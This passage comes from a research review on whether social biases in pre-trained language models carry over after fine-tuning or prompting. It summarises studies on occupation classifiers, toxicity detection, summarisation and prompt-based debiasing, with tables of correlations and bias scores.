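Arzaghi and colleagues removed most of the measured gender bias from their models before fine-tuning, yet the gap between women and men on the income task barely narrowed. Either their score missed much of the bias in the models, or the gap also has another source, such as the data used for fine-tuning. Three years earlier, Steed and colleagues had framed the possible link between bias before and after fine-tuning as the bias transfer hypothesis. The strong form is that stereotypes in a pre-trained model carry over into the fine-tuned model and do harm there. A weaker form is that the pre-trained model determines most of the harm.

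If the bias transfer hypothesis is false, removing bias from a model before release will not protect the applications built on it, so every developer has to check the task data and the finished system for bias.

### Two possible sources

To build an occupation classifier from RoBERTa, a developer replaces the layer that predicts hidden words with a new layer that turns the model's vector for a biography into a score for each occupation. The new layer starts with random weights, so its first predictions are arbitrary. For each batch of biographies, the training program compares the predictions with the correct occupations and slightly adjusts every weight, from the new layer down to the word vectors, to make the correct occupations more probable.

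Bias in the fine-tuned classifier can therefore come from the pretrained weights or from the task data. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) divides bias in the task data into two kinds. Instance-related bias is in the text itself, as in a sentence that calls all Muslims terrorists. Label-related bias arises when a harmless text has a biased label. For example, if annotators mark "A woman is walking" as following from "A nurse is walking", the model learns that nurses are women, even though neither sentence expresses a stereotype.

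The two sources are hard to separate because they tend to contain the same biases. Pre-training text and online biographies both come largely from the web, where most of the surgeons described are men. Upstream and downstream scores could therefore rise and fall together even if fine-tuning erased everything the model had learned about surgeons in pre-training.

### Changing the pre-trained model

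Steed and colleagues tried to separate the sources of bias by changing one at a time. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.

For occupations, they measured upstream bias with the log-probability score, using sentences such as "She applied for the position of surgeon". For toxicity, RoBERTa completed sentences about people from various groups, and a sentiment classifier rated how negative its 20 most probable words were. The downstream measures were the two ratios described earlier. For occupations, this was the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's, and for toxicity, the ratio of the false positive rate for comments mentioning a group to the overall false positive rate.

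In the unmodified model, upstream and downstream bias had a correlation of 0.43 across the 28 occupations and 0.59 across the 50 terms for groups. Transfer would produce such correlations, but so would a common culture behind both sets of data. Steed and colleagues therefore altered the model before fine-tuning. In some runs they gave it random weights, so that it had no pre-training at all, and in others they added random noise to its word vectors. They also applied SentDebias, which estimates the directions in which vectors differ by gender and subtracts each vector's component along them:

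new vector = old vector − γ × component along the gender directions

When γ is 1, the component disappears. Steed and colleagues tried values from −50, which greatly exaggerates the component, to 50, which exaggerates it in the opposite direction.

The table gives the correlation between each altered model's biases and those of the unmodified model, across occupations or group terms.

| Change before fine-tuning | Occupations, upstream | Occupations, downstream | Toxicity, upstream | Toxicity, downstream |
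|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |

The first row is the most informative. Without pre-training, the upstream pattern disappeared, but the occupation classifier had almost the same biases as before, and its accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 80.4%. Training on the biographies alone is evidently enough to produce these biases. SentDebias lowered the upstream score, but at every setting the classifier's rate of recognising surgeons was still about 1.3 times as high for men as for women.

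The toxicity results are more mixed. Adding noise or skipping pre-training slightly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. The classifier without pre-training was also much less accurate (67.4% compared with 94.3%), so its errors are hard to compare with those of the original.

In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) object to the SentDebias test, arguing that SentDebias leaves the model's inner layers unchanged, so the log-probability score can fall while the association remains. When they reversed the score, predicting the stereotyped word from the gendered one, SentDebias still had the lowest bias of the methods they compared, so the objection may not matter much in practice. The objection does not apply to the runs without pre-training.

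### What the task data explain

Steed and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each source contributes when the other is held constant. For the biographies, it has this form:

log (women's rate ÷ men's rate) = β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of women in the occupation's biographies + adjustments for the template and the version of the model

Across all the pre-trained versions, the coefficient on upstream bias (β₁) was −0.018 and the coefficient on the share of women (β₂) was 0.633. If the share of women rises by ten percentage points, the logarithm rises by about 0.063, so the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates rises by 6.5%. Lowering the upstream score by 0.3, about as much as SentDebias lowered it for nurses, is associated with a rise of only 0.5%. In the unmodified model, upstream bias alone explained about 3% of the variation in the ratio, and adding the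 share of women raised this to 50%.

For toxicity, a ten-point rise in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% rise in the false positive ratio. A one-standard-deviation increase in upstream negative sentiment was associated with a smaller but not negligible rise of 3.7%. Steed and colleagues conclude that the task data explain most of the correlation between upstream and downstream bias in both tasks. If so, the coefficient for upstream bias should shrink once the regression includes the task data. For the biographies, it went from slightly positive to slightly negative, but for the unmodified toxicity model it barely changed, from 0.569 to 0.568, when the share of toxic mentions was added. The pre-trained model's associations therefore seem to contain information about toxicity errors that this measure of the task data does not.

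Occupations with a low share of women in the biographies probably have a low share in the pre-training text too, so β₂ may include some of what the model learned before fine-tuning.

### Changing the task data

To test whether the share of women in each occupation caused the gaps, Steed and colleagues deleted biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. The resulting biases still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. Orgad and colleagues reduced bias more with the same kind of deletion, at least until they retrained the final layer. Their biographies still contained names and pronouns, so balancing could break a direct link between "she" and an occupation. The biographies that Steed and colleagues used had no pronouns, so the classifier may have relied on subtler clues that balancing does not affect.

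In the toxicity experiment, Steed and colleagues removed all training comments that mentioned the groups, for models with and without pre-training. They again correlated the results with the biases of the unmodified system.

| | All comments kept | Comments mentioning the groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Not pre-trained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared only when the bias from both pre-training and the task data was gone. The pre-trained classifier labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned this from insults on the web. A model with no pre-training acquired the same biases from a few mentions in the task data. Either source can be enough to produce the bias, which helps explain why removing only one had so little effect.

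Arzaghi and colleagues found a similar result on one of their datasets. They trained a simple classifier on Llama's vectors to predict whether people had jobs, and the shares of women and men it predicted to be employed differed by 0.084. Debiasing Llama beforehand reduced this gap to 0.071, and adding gender-swapped copies of the task data reduced it to 0.080. Doing both reduced it to 0.014, with similar results for Gemma and Phi. Combining the two methods brought no such improvement on the income data, or on the employment data when they fine-tuned the models instead of freezing them.

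### Which repairs survive fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that reducing a model's bias can still have an effect after the model is fine-tuned on new data. They first trained RoBERTa on one labelled task while reducing its bias on that task. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset, with no further measures against bias.

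For hate speech, the first stage penalised the model when its predictions depended heavily on the names of groups. For dialect and gender, a second network was trained to predict the dialect of a text or the gender of the person in it from the model's vectors, and the model was trained to make that prediction difficult.

The hate speech scores in the table add up how far the false positive rate for each group's name is from the overall rate. The posts come from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Lower numbers are better, except for the tweets.

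| Training | Hate speech, Gab | Hate speech, Stormfront | African American English tweets accepted as harmless | WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final task only | 20.0 | 11.5 | 78.8% | 8.0 |
| Earlier task without mitigation | 14.0 | 8.3 | 79.0% | 10.5 |
| Earlier task with mitigation | 12.2 | 6.9 | 81.2% | 9.3 |
| Mitigation during the final task | 4.2 | 3.8 | 77.5% | – |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of mitigation, and the results were better with mitigation in all four comparisons. But most of the improvement for hate speech came from the additional training on a similar dataset, and the further gain from mitigation was no larger than the variation between runs. For coreference, training on the biographies first increased the bias, and mitigation reversed only about half of the increase. Mitigation had a clearer effect when the two stages used different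 halves of the Gab data, lowering the score from 17.7 to 10.0.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the effect lasts because, after the repair, group names had little influence on the model's predictions and small changes to the weights did little to alter that influence. Fine-tuning therefore had no strong tendency to restore it. Freezing the repaired layers increased bias in two of three tests, possibly because a frozen model cannot learn the new task well and relies on crude clues instead.

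This is evidence that early repairs can help, but Jin and colleagues did not measure an intrinsic score, so it is not evidence that such a score predicts task bias. Their repair trained the model's behavior on a related task. Steed and colleagues saw no conflict with their own results, because the repair was itself a form of fine-tuning.

Kaneko and colleagues got worse results from debiasing methods aimed at general word associations. They applied three such methods to seven masked models, for a total of 28 models including the originals. One method removes gender information from the vectors, another continues training on text with the genders swapped, and the third randomly disables more of the network during further training. All three lowered the bias scores on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a version of All Unmasked Likelihood.

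After fine-tuning, the debiased models were generally less biased than the originals at judging whether sentences have similar meanings, but generally more biased at classifying occupations and at natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The similarity task had only 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 and 392,700 for the other two. Kaneko and colleagues think the shorter training preserved more of the debiasing.

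They also measured downstream bias in two of the models every 500 steps during fine-tuning. It rose in both the original and debiased versions, and they concluded that debiased models relearn bias. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the gap between genders can grow as the classifier learns the task. Early in training, the classifier recognises few surgeons of either gender, so the gap is small regardless of any bias in its weights. Comparing debiased models with their originals after training is more informative.

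Across the 28 models, the rank correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.53, and only two of the nine were significant. When Kaneko and colleagues recomputed the intrinsic scores after fine-tuning, only one correlation was significant. They contrast their work with that of Jin and colleagues, who tested only one model, RoBERTa, but used six datasets, not two as Kaneko and colleagues say.

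Tokpo and colleagues tested BERT and ALBERT and found that none of three debiasing methods consistently reduced the gap in true positive rates on its own. This may be partly because the methods hid bias instead of removing it. One method sharply lowered the SEAT score but raised the log-probability score, while SentDebias did the reverse. After SentDebias, a probe could still predict the gender stereotype of words such as "nurse" from ALBERT's vectors almost as accurately as before, though with less confidence.

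Changing the task data worked better. Tokpo and colleagues reduced the gap either by removing gendered words and names from the training texts or by adding a gender-swapped copy of every text. The gap was smallest when they swapped genders in the pre-training text as well as the task data. Balancing failed in the experiments of Steed and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because the methods differ. Balancing changes how many nurses are women, while swapping gives the classifier the same biography about a woman and about a man, with the same correct answer.

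### Summaries that invent a nationality

All these tasks ask for a classification or a judgement, so fine-tuning gives the model a new output layer. A model that writes summaries keeps the layer it used to predict words, so associations from pre-training can appear in its text. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues replaced the names of people in Wikipedia biographies with those of people from other countries. In one biography, the French sprinter Antoine Richard became Naoki Tsukahara, but the text still described him as French. A BART model fine-tuned to summarise news wrote that he was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

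Ladhak and colleagues counted how often a summary gave the nationality suggested by the new name instead of the one in the text. For the upstream measure, they had the pre-trained model complete sentences of the form "… is a citizen of …" and counted how often its first choice matched the name. The table gives percentages for BART by the region of the inserted name.

| | Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
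|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality guessed from the name before fine-tuning | 14.3 | 54.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| Invented nationality, all weights trained | 2.8 | 13.1 | 27.1 | 3.7 |
| Invented nationality, adapters trained | 2.1 | 8.1 | 12.8 | 1.4 |
| Invented nationality, last layer trained | 0.7 | 3.0 | 11.6 | 1.0 |

Across countries, the rank correlation between the upstream measure and the rate of invented nationalities was about 0.8. It was also about 0.8 for PEGASUS, which makes fewer such errors because it copies longer passages from the original. When Ladhak and colleagues fine-tuned BART on two other news collections, the errors were rarer but the correlations were higher, at 0.91 and 0.94.

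The fine-tuning method had a large effect on how often BART invented a nationality. Training only adapters, which are small layers inserted into the model, roughly halved the overall error rate, from 12.9% to 6.7%, with a small loss in summary quality. Training only the last layer lowered the rate to 4.6%, but those summaries were worse and copied more of the text. Neither method did much to change the distribution of errors across countries, which pre-training seems to have determined.

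Ladhak and colleagues did not alter the pre-trained models, so the correlation could partly reflect links between names and countries in the news used for fine-tuning. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the pattern persisted across three datasets. The association between names and countries is also unusually strong. BART predicted the country correctly for 92% of Vietnamese names, and few social stereotypes are likely to be so consistent in the training text.

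### How much fine-tuning leaves in place

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing the pattern of bias with its amount. Both can also depend on how much task data there is and how many weights fine-tuning is allowed to change. Recent research on these questions mostly concerns larger models.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo and T5, separately on each of two instruction datasets. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Only a few of these, such as stereotyping, are social biases. If the instruction data determined the biases, models tuned on the same data should have the most similar biases.

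Models with the same pre-training were more alike than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well a grouping fits, grouping by pre-training scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both values are low, so the groups overlapped considerably, but the same ordering appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

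These experiments also suggest that a bias can originate in pre-training even if tests of the pre-trained model don't detect it. Before instruction tuning, OLMo and T5 showed almost no bias on one measure of how far beliefs distort logical judgements, scoring 0.04 and −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Afterwards, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction datasets, most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their pre-training.

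Itzhak and colleagues mainly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The Llama 2 and Mistral models gave the same result after full fine-tuning, which suggests that existing biases did not persist merely because LoRA makes such a limited change. LoRA can also change a bias considerably when the training data are chosen for that purpose. *PRIDE* (2025) used it to reduce measured bias against queer identities, with a large and statistically significant effect. Training only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input, made no significant difference.

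In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), weight changes that debiased the original Llama and Mistral models also worked when added to their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning had apparently left the relevant associations largely intact. This does not establish the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning an unbiased model would produce an unbiased one, because the weight changes were added after instruction tuning, and no later training could undo them.

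Enough adaptation may make the starting model matter less. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases of the original image classifiers reappeared in new tasks, but *From Global to Local* (2025) found no consistent transfer in CLIP, a type of model that links images with text. The average similarity between the internal representations of different models rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after adaptation, perhaps because the training aligned them all with the same frozen language model.

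Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2025), in *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation*, likewise attribute the low correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic scores to the weight changes made in fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* reports that biases do transfer when a model is adapted by prompting, which leaves its weights unchanged.

The review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does not reflect these disagreements. It cites Jin and colleagues in recommending upstream mitigation as an effective way to reduce bias transfer, but their results support a narrower recommendation, which is to repair a model on a task close to the final one and then test the finished system.

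### How "intrinsic" came to mean "before fine-tuning"

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had used "intrinsic" for metrics applied directly to embeddings. In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers took intrinsic measurements mostly from the pre-trained model and extrinsic ones from the finished classifier, so the two kinds of measurement usually also differed in when they were taken.

Two papers used "intrinsic" to describe how they measured bias, regardless of the stage of training. Steed and colleagues also computed the log-probability score after fine-tuning and still called it intrinsic. That score depended heavily on the share of women in the task data, and the upstream score had no detectable effect on it. Kaneko and colleagues likewise computed intrinsic scores for fine-tuned models.

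Tokpo and colleagues instead defined intrinsic bias as bias in a pre-trained model, and extrinsic bias as bias in the downstream models built on it. Ladhak and colleagues also used "intrinsic bias" for associations in pre-trained models. Under this definition, a log-probability score computed after fine-tuning no longer clearly counts as intrinsic, but a question-answering test can count if it is run before the model is adapted. Arzaghi and colleagues list BBQ among the benchmarks for intrinsic bias, and the models they call "pretrained" had already undergone instruction tuning.

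## Prompting and in-context learning

A fine-tuned model's biases can come from pre-training or from the task data. With prompting, the weights stay fixed, so the pre-trained model and the adapted system are the same network given different text. Any bias in the answers has to come from those weights or from the prompt.

Some transfer is therefore almost inevitable, but a score measured without a task prompt may not predict how the model behaves with one.

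### One sentence, three inputs

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this with WinoBias, a test of pronouns and occupations, on four causal models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B (the numbers are billions of weights). One of their example sentences is "The doctor asked the nurse how her day was". In simplified form, it can become three different inputs.

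| Input | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Bare continuation | The sentence, then an unfinished one such as "'Her' refers to the" |
| Zero-shot question | An instruction to choose the right option, the sentence, a question about who "her" is, and three options: the doctor, the nurse, unknown |
| Few-shot prompt | Three similar questions with their answers, then the zero-shot question |

The few-shot prompt contains three solved questions, one with an answer that fits a stereotype, one with an answer that contradicts a stereotype, and one with the answer "unknown".

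Sivakumar and colleagues count the bare continuation as the intrinsic measurement, since it uses only the next-word prediction that the model learned in pre-training. They apply the same metric to all three inputs:

selection bias of an occupation = percentage of sentences with a male pronoun in which the model picks it − percentage of sentences with a female pronoun in which the model picks it

If a model picks the carpenter in 70% of the sentences with "he" or "his" and in 40% of those with "she" or "her", the selection bias for carpenters is 30 points. The right answer does not depend on the pronoun's gender, so a perfect system would score 0. The aggregate bias is the average absolute score across the 40 occupations.

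The table gives the aggregate bias for each input, and the correlation across occupations between the bare continuation and each kind of prompt.

| Model | Bare continuation | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Correlation, zero-shot | Correlation, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 | 27.79 | 25.72 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 9.88 | 11.18 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 28.23 | 27.07 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
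| Mistral 7B | 34.06 | – | 29.15 | – | 0.98 |

The published zero-shot results for Mistral are identical to those for Llama 3 8B, which must be a copying error, so the table omits them.

These correlations are far higher than almost any in the research on fine-tuning. With 40 occupations, a correlation of 0.94 is compatible with a true value between about 0.89 and 0.97. Asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before answering also gave a correlation of 0.98. Sivakumar and colleagues write that this reasoning made the model fairer than the other prompts did, but their own figures show that it made the model less fair, with an aggregate bias of 34.41.

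### The same pattern, a different amount

The amount of bias can change greatly even when the correlation across occupations is strong. In Llama 3 70B, a zero-shot question cut the aggregate bias by more than half, from 21.96 to 9.88, while the correlation was 0.94.

Results for different kinds of sentence suggest why the amount changes. Sivakumar and colleagues call half of the WinoBias sentences "ambiguous" because grammar alone does not settle whom the pronoun refers to. For Llama 3 8B, the zero-shot question reduced bias on the grammatically clear sentences from 27.73 to 7.30 and raised accuracy on them from 81% to 95%, but bias on the ambiguous sentences rose slightly, from 46.01 to 48.69. Apparently, the question got the model to do the task properly, but the model still relied on stereotypes where the grammar gave no answer. In Llama 3 70B, bias fell on both kinds of sentence.

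The ranking of the models was less stable. Llama 3 70B had the lowest bias on every input, but the order of the other three depended on the input. Llama 3 8B had the highest bias of the four in the bare continuation and the second lowest with a few-shot prompt. Four models are too few to show whether intrinsic scores help a developer choose among models.

Even within a model, the correlation is less informative than it looks. WinoBias contains 20 stereotypically male occupations and 20 stereotypically female ones, and the models mostly followed these stereotypes. Any two sets of scores that favour men in the first group and women in the second will correlate strongly, even if their rankings within each group are unrelated. Sivakumar and colleagues did not compare one model's bare continuations with another model's prompted answers. If those also correlated above 0.9, the result would reflect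 stereotypes shared by all the models, and official employment statistics might predict the pattern about as well as testing the model would.

The design also makes agreement more likely, because both measurements use the same sentences, occupations and metric, and the bare continuation already requires the model to resolve a pronoun. This removes the mismatch between metrics that concerned Cao and colleagues, which helps in testing whether an association persists. But an auditor usually wants to use a general score to predict behaviour on a different task, which this experiment does not test.

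### Models that had already been through instruction tuning

All four models in the main tests were instruction-tuned. The "intrinsic" scores therefore describe models that had already undergone one kind of adaptation, and the experiment compares two ways of questioning them.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tested the base versions of Mistral and Falcon, which had no instruction tuning. Correlations between the bare continuation and the prompted answers were between 0.96 and 0.98, so the main result does not depend on instruction tuning.

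They also compared the bare continuations of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Falcon. Instruction tuning barely changed the pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation between versions of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. It reduced aggregate bias a little, from 40.87 to 34.06 in Mistral and from 30.93 to 29.46 in Falcon. Developers of newer models may train much harder against stereotypes, so this comparison does not establish how instruction tuning affects bias in general.

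### Traits other than gender

For other traits, Sivakumar and colleagues used a version of BBQ and a different metric. For each group, they divided the number of times the model chose that group in answer to a negative question, such as who was rude, by the total number of times it chose that group. A score of 0.5 means no bias.

For Llama 3 8B with a zero-shot prompt, the correlations with the intrinsic scores were 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.81 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. The high correlation for age is weak evidence because it covers only two groups, old and not old, each measured with five random seeds. With two groups, a correlation shows little more than whether the same group fares worse on both measures. The correlations for religion and nationality are more informative because they cover more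 groups, and they were moderate. The paper also omits traits without statistically significant results, so the typical correlation across all of BBQ may be lower.

### Changing the examples and the instructions

A few-shot prompt can itself contain stereotypes, so Sivakumar and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with prompts of 20 to 100 solved questions whose answers followed stereotypes, contradicted them, or mixed the two. The correlation with the intrinsic scores never fell below 0.90.

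The amount of bias varied much more. Aggregate bias was 30.64 with 100 examples that followed stereotypes and 20.55 with 100 that contradicted them. A mixture gave 18.25, but accuracy fell to 83%, so some of the reduction may come from the model doing the task less well. Bias was lowest, at 15.13, with 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes and used the model's most biased occupations most often. On grammatically clear sentences, that prompt often reversed the direction of an occupation's bias, but the overall correlation was still 0.91.

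*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of this study, tested whether instructions could raise or lower the bias of the same four models. The instructions were either to promote gender equality or to answer as a misogynist would. The correlations stayed at 0.92 or above. For Llama 3 70B, the misogynistic instruction nearly doubled the aggregate bias, from 9.88 to 18.48, with a correlation of 0.96.

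Instructions to be fair had much less effect. Mackraz and colleagues tried eleven and reported the best one for each model. Even the best zero-shot instruction for Llama 3 70B gave slightly higher bias than the neutral prompt (11.81), as did the best one for Falcon.

The later study added more elaborate remedies. In a causality-based method, the model receives the question first with neutral placeholders in place of the people and then with the original words, to encourage it to reason from facts. Another method starts the prompt with a false generalisation that reverses the stereotypes, such as "All flutists are men, and all drummers are women". The table gives the aggregate bias with each zero-shot prompt, and its correlation with the intrinsic scores in brackets.

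| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Falcon 40B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 27.79 (0.98) | 9.88 (0.94) | 28.23 (0.97) | – |
| Instruction to be fair | 25.83 (0.96) | 11.81 (0.94) | 29.72 (0.98) | 27.10 (0.98) |
| Causality-based method | 5.67 (0.69) | 5.98 (0.88) | 17.98 (0.93) | 16.39 (0.95) |
| Reversed stereotypes | 18.05 (−0.62) | 28.96 (−0.80) | 15.48 (0.87) | 15.88 (−0.56) |

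Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that no prompt-based remedy works consistently across models, tasks and traits. They judge a remedy partly by whether it "breaks" bias transfer by lowering the correlation, which is a poor criterion. Judged by the correlation, the reversed stereotypes worked best on Llama 3 70B, but they nearly tripled the bias and turned it against the other gender. The causality-based method left the correlation in that model at 0.88 but reduced the bias to 5.98, which is better for the people the system describes.

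The causality-based method did well at reducing bias on WinoBias in every model with a usable baseline. It worked less well on BBQ, where it lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions about nationality from 91% to 81%. Another method, which gave the model a role and had it reflect on its answer, cut accuracy on questions about sexual orientation from 92% to 54%. A correlation near zero is not a success if the model can no longer answer the question. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model*, likewise warn of a potential "false prosperity" in this line of work.

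People with access to the network can change it directly instead. Sivakumar and colleagues looked at Mistral's 1,024 attention heads, the components that determine which other words the model draws on when it processes a word. The heads behaved almost identically with and without the zero-shot prompt, which fits the strong correlation. Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with its average lowered the intrinsic bias from 34.06 to 26.95. Doing the same to twenty heads worked less well. The researchers did not report whether either change reduced bias after prompting.

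### Fine-tuning and prompting compared directly

Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024), in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, tested eight small models from the LaMini family, with between 61 and 256 million weights. They measured each model's intrinsic bias with StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a similar benchmark that compares sentences about women and men. They then adapted each model to question answering, natural language inference and coreference resolution, both by fine-tuning it and by putting 16 examples of the task in its prompt, and measured gender bias on each task.

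Across the eight models, the correlations between intrinsic and extrinsic scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.25 after fine-tuning and from 0.29 to 0.44 with in-context learning. The correlation was higher with in-context learning in all nine pairings of an intrinsic benchmark with a task. That consistency is suggestive, but all nine pairings use the same eight models. With so few models, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.38 to 0.87.

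Kaneko and colleagues attribute the difference to how much adaptation changes a model. As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between the internal vectors of the original models and those of debiased versions. The average similarity was between 0.73 and 0.87 when they debiased with prompts, and between 0.51 and 0.66 when they debiased by further training. These results fit their explanation but do not test it directly. Cosine similarity measures change in the vectors a model produces, not in its weights, which prompting leaves unchanged. The comparison also used debiased models, whereas the weak correlations came from models fine-tuned on tasks. A direct test would fine-tune one model by different amounts and check whether the correlation declines as the weights change more.

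The correlations of about 0.4 are compatible with those above 0.9 in *Bias after Prompting* because the two studies compare different things. Kaneko and colleagues asked whether more biased models stay more biased, using different metrics before and after. Their result is more relevant to someone choosing a model by its StereoSet score, and it gives little reason to rely on that score. They warn that deploying a model without testing it on the task would be substantially risky.

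### The prompt as part of the instrument

When researchers adapt a model with a few lines of text, a change in wording slightly alters both the system and the test, and they cannot easily tell the two changes apart.

Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, gave 12 models the gender questions from BBQ in nine formats. The formats differed only in the instruction, which was reworded or omitted, and in whether capital or small letters marked the options. For questions with enough information to answer, they measured bias as the difference in accuracy between cases where the right answer fits the stereotype and those where it contradicts it. In the zero-shot tests, a model's highest and lowest bias scores differed by 13 to 34 points. Adding four solved examples usually narrowed the gap, but it still reached 21 points in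 one model.

The ranking of the models also changed with the format, especially on questions without enough information. Changing the format could even reverse the effect of an instruction to avoid stereotypes. However, the models were from 2022 and 2023, and most answered about a third of the questions correctly, about as well as guessing among three options. Models that barely understand the questions may well be sensitive to superficial details of the format.

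Newer models are less sensitive to the wording of a question, but their answers still sometimes change with it. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. They worded the question in five equivalent ways, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

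Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording. When Gan and colleagues asked the same question three times, 6.3% of the answers changed, compared with an average of 10.5% for three different wordings. The difference of about four percentage points is the effect of wording alone. This effect varied between models, and the range of uncertainty for models in general includes zero.

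The share of stereotypes a model endorsed varied by 5 to 14 points across the five wordings. The ranking of the models mostly stayed the same, although one wording reordered the middle. Changing the task affected the ranking more. When Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into tasks resembling BBQ, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and a fourth benchmark, nine of the 28 pairs of models swapped places at least once.

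Measured bias depends on the answer format too. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three models BBQ's gender questions in multiple-choice, rating-scale and open-ended formats. In the version of the mathematics question where the boy is afraid of failing, Gemma 12B chose "undetermined" when asked in multiple choice who was bad at maths, strongly disagreed on the rating scale that the boy was, and named the boy in its open-ended answer. The format also changed which models looked more biased.

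*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect from asking about two groups together. It scored preference for a stereotype from −1 to 1. On stereotypes taken from Reddit, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.75 when it had to choose between a stereotype and its opposite, but had an absolute score of only 0.13 when it judged each on its own. The difference between the two kinds of question disappeared when the text contained enough information to answer. Stereotypes had the most influence when the model had little other information, as with the ambiguous WinoBias sentences.

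Other recent studies found that bias was more stable across prompts, mostly in its pattern. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured models' attitudes towards politicians, countries and companies, and found that the pattern hardly changed with the prompt. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked two recent models to rate how intelligent the people in various places are. Under every wording, Jev-1.14 gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality. The correlations were between −0.72 and −0.76 when the prompt gave coordinates. GPT-6 Luna showed the same pattern, except in a case where the rating scale ran backwards.

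The measured effect of a change to a model can depend on the prompt. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) examined quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. For one small model, quantization reduced the share of biased answers under all five prompts, but the reduction ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. For some other models, whether the share rose or fell depended on the prompt.

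An intrinsic score taken from a bare continuation also depends on wording, because the unfinished sentence is itself a prompt. When Sivakumar and colleagues adapted BBQ, they first tried openings such as "The person who ran away from the police was", and the model continued with phrases like "the one who was guilty". They got usable answers only after rewriting the opening to include the question. So when aggregate bias is lower with the zero-shot question than with the bare continuation, some of the difference may come from the wording of the opening, and a different opening could have made it larger or smaller.

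Researchers can reduce this problem without collecting more answers. Gan and colleagues compared audits of 200 answers per model with the average over 360 prompt templates. Audits that used a single template were off by 10.6 percentage points on average. Spreading the same number of answers at random across the templates cut the error to 1.9 points.

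## From word associations to decisions in instruction-tuned models

Instruction-tuned chat models often give neutral answers to direct questions about social groups. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. But when they asked it to assign a workshop on weddings and a workshop on management to a married couple, Julia and Ben, it tended to give Julia the one on weddings.

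Developers of instruction-tuned models often keep the weights and vectors private, so outside auditors can't compute WEAT. Researchers instead use prompts to elicit a model's associations, then compare these with its decisions about people.

### Implicit and explicit bias

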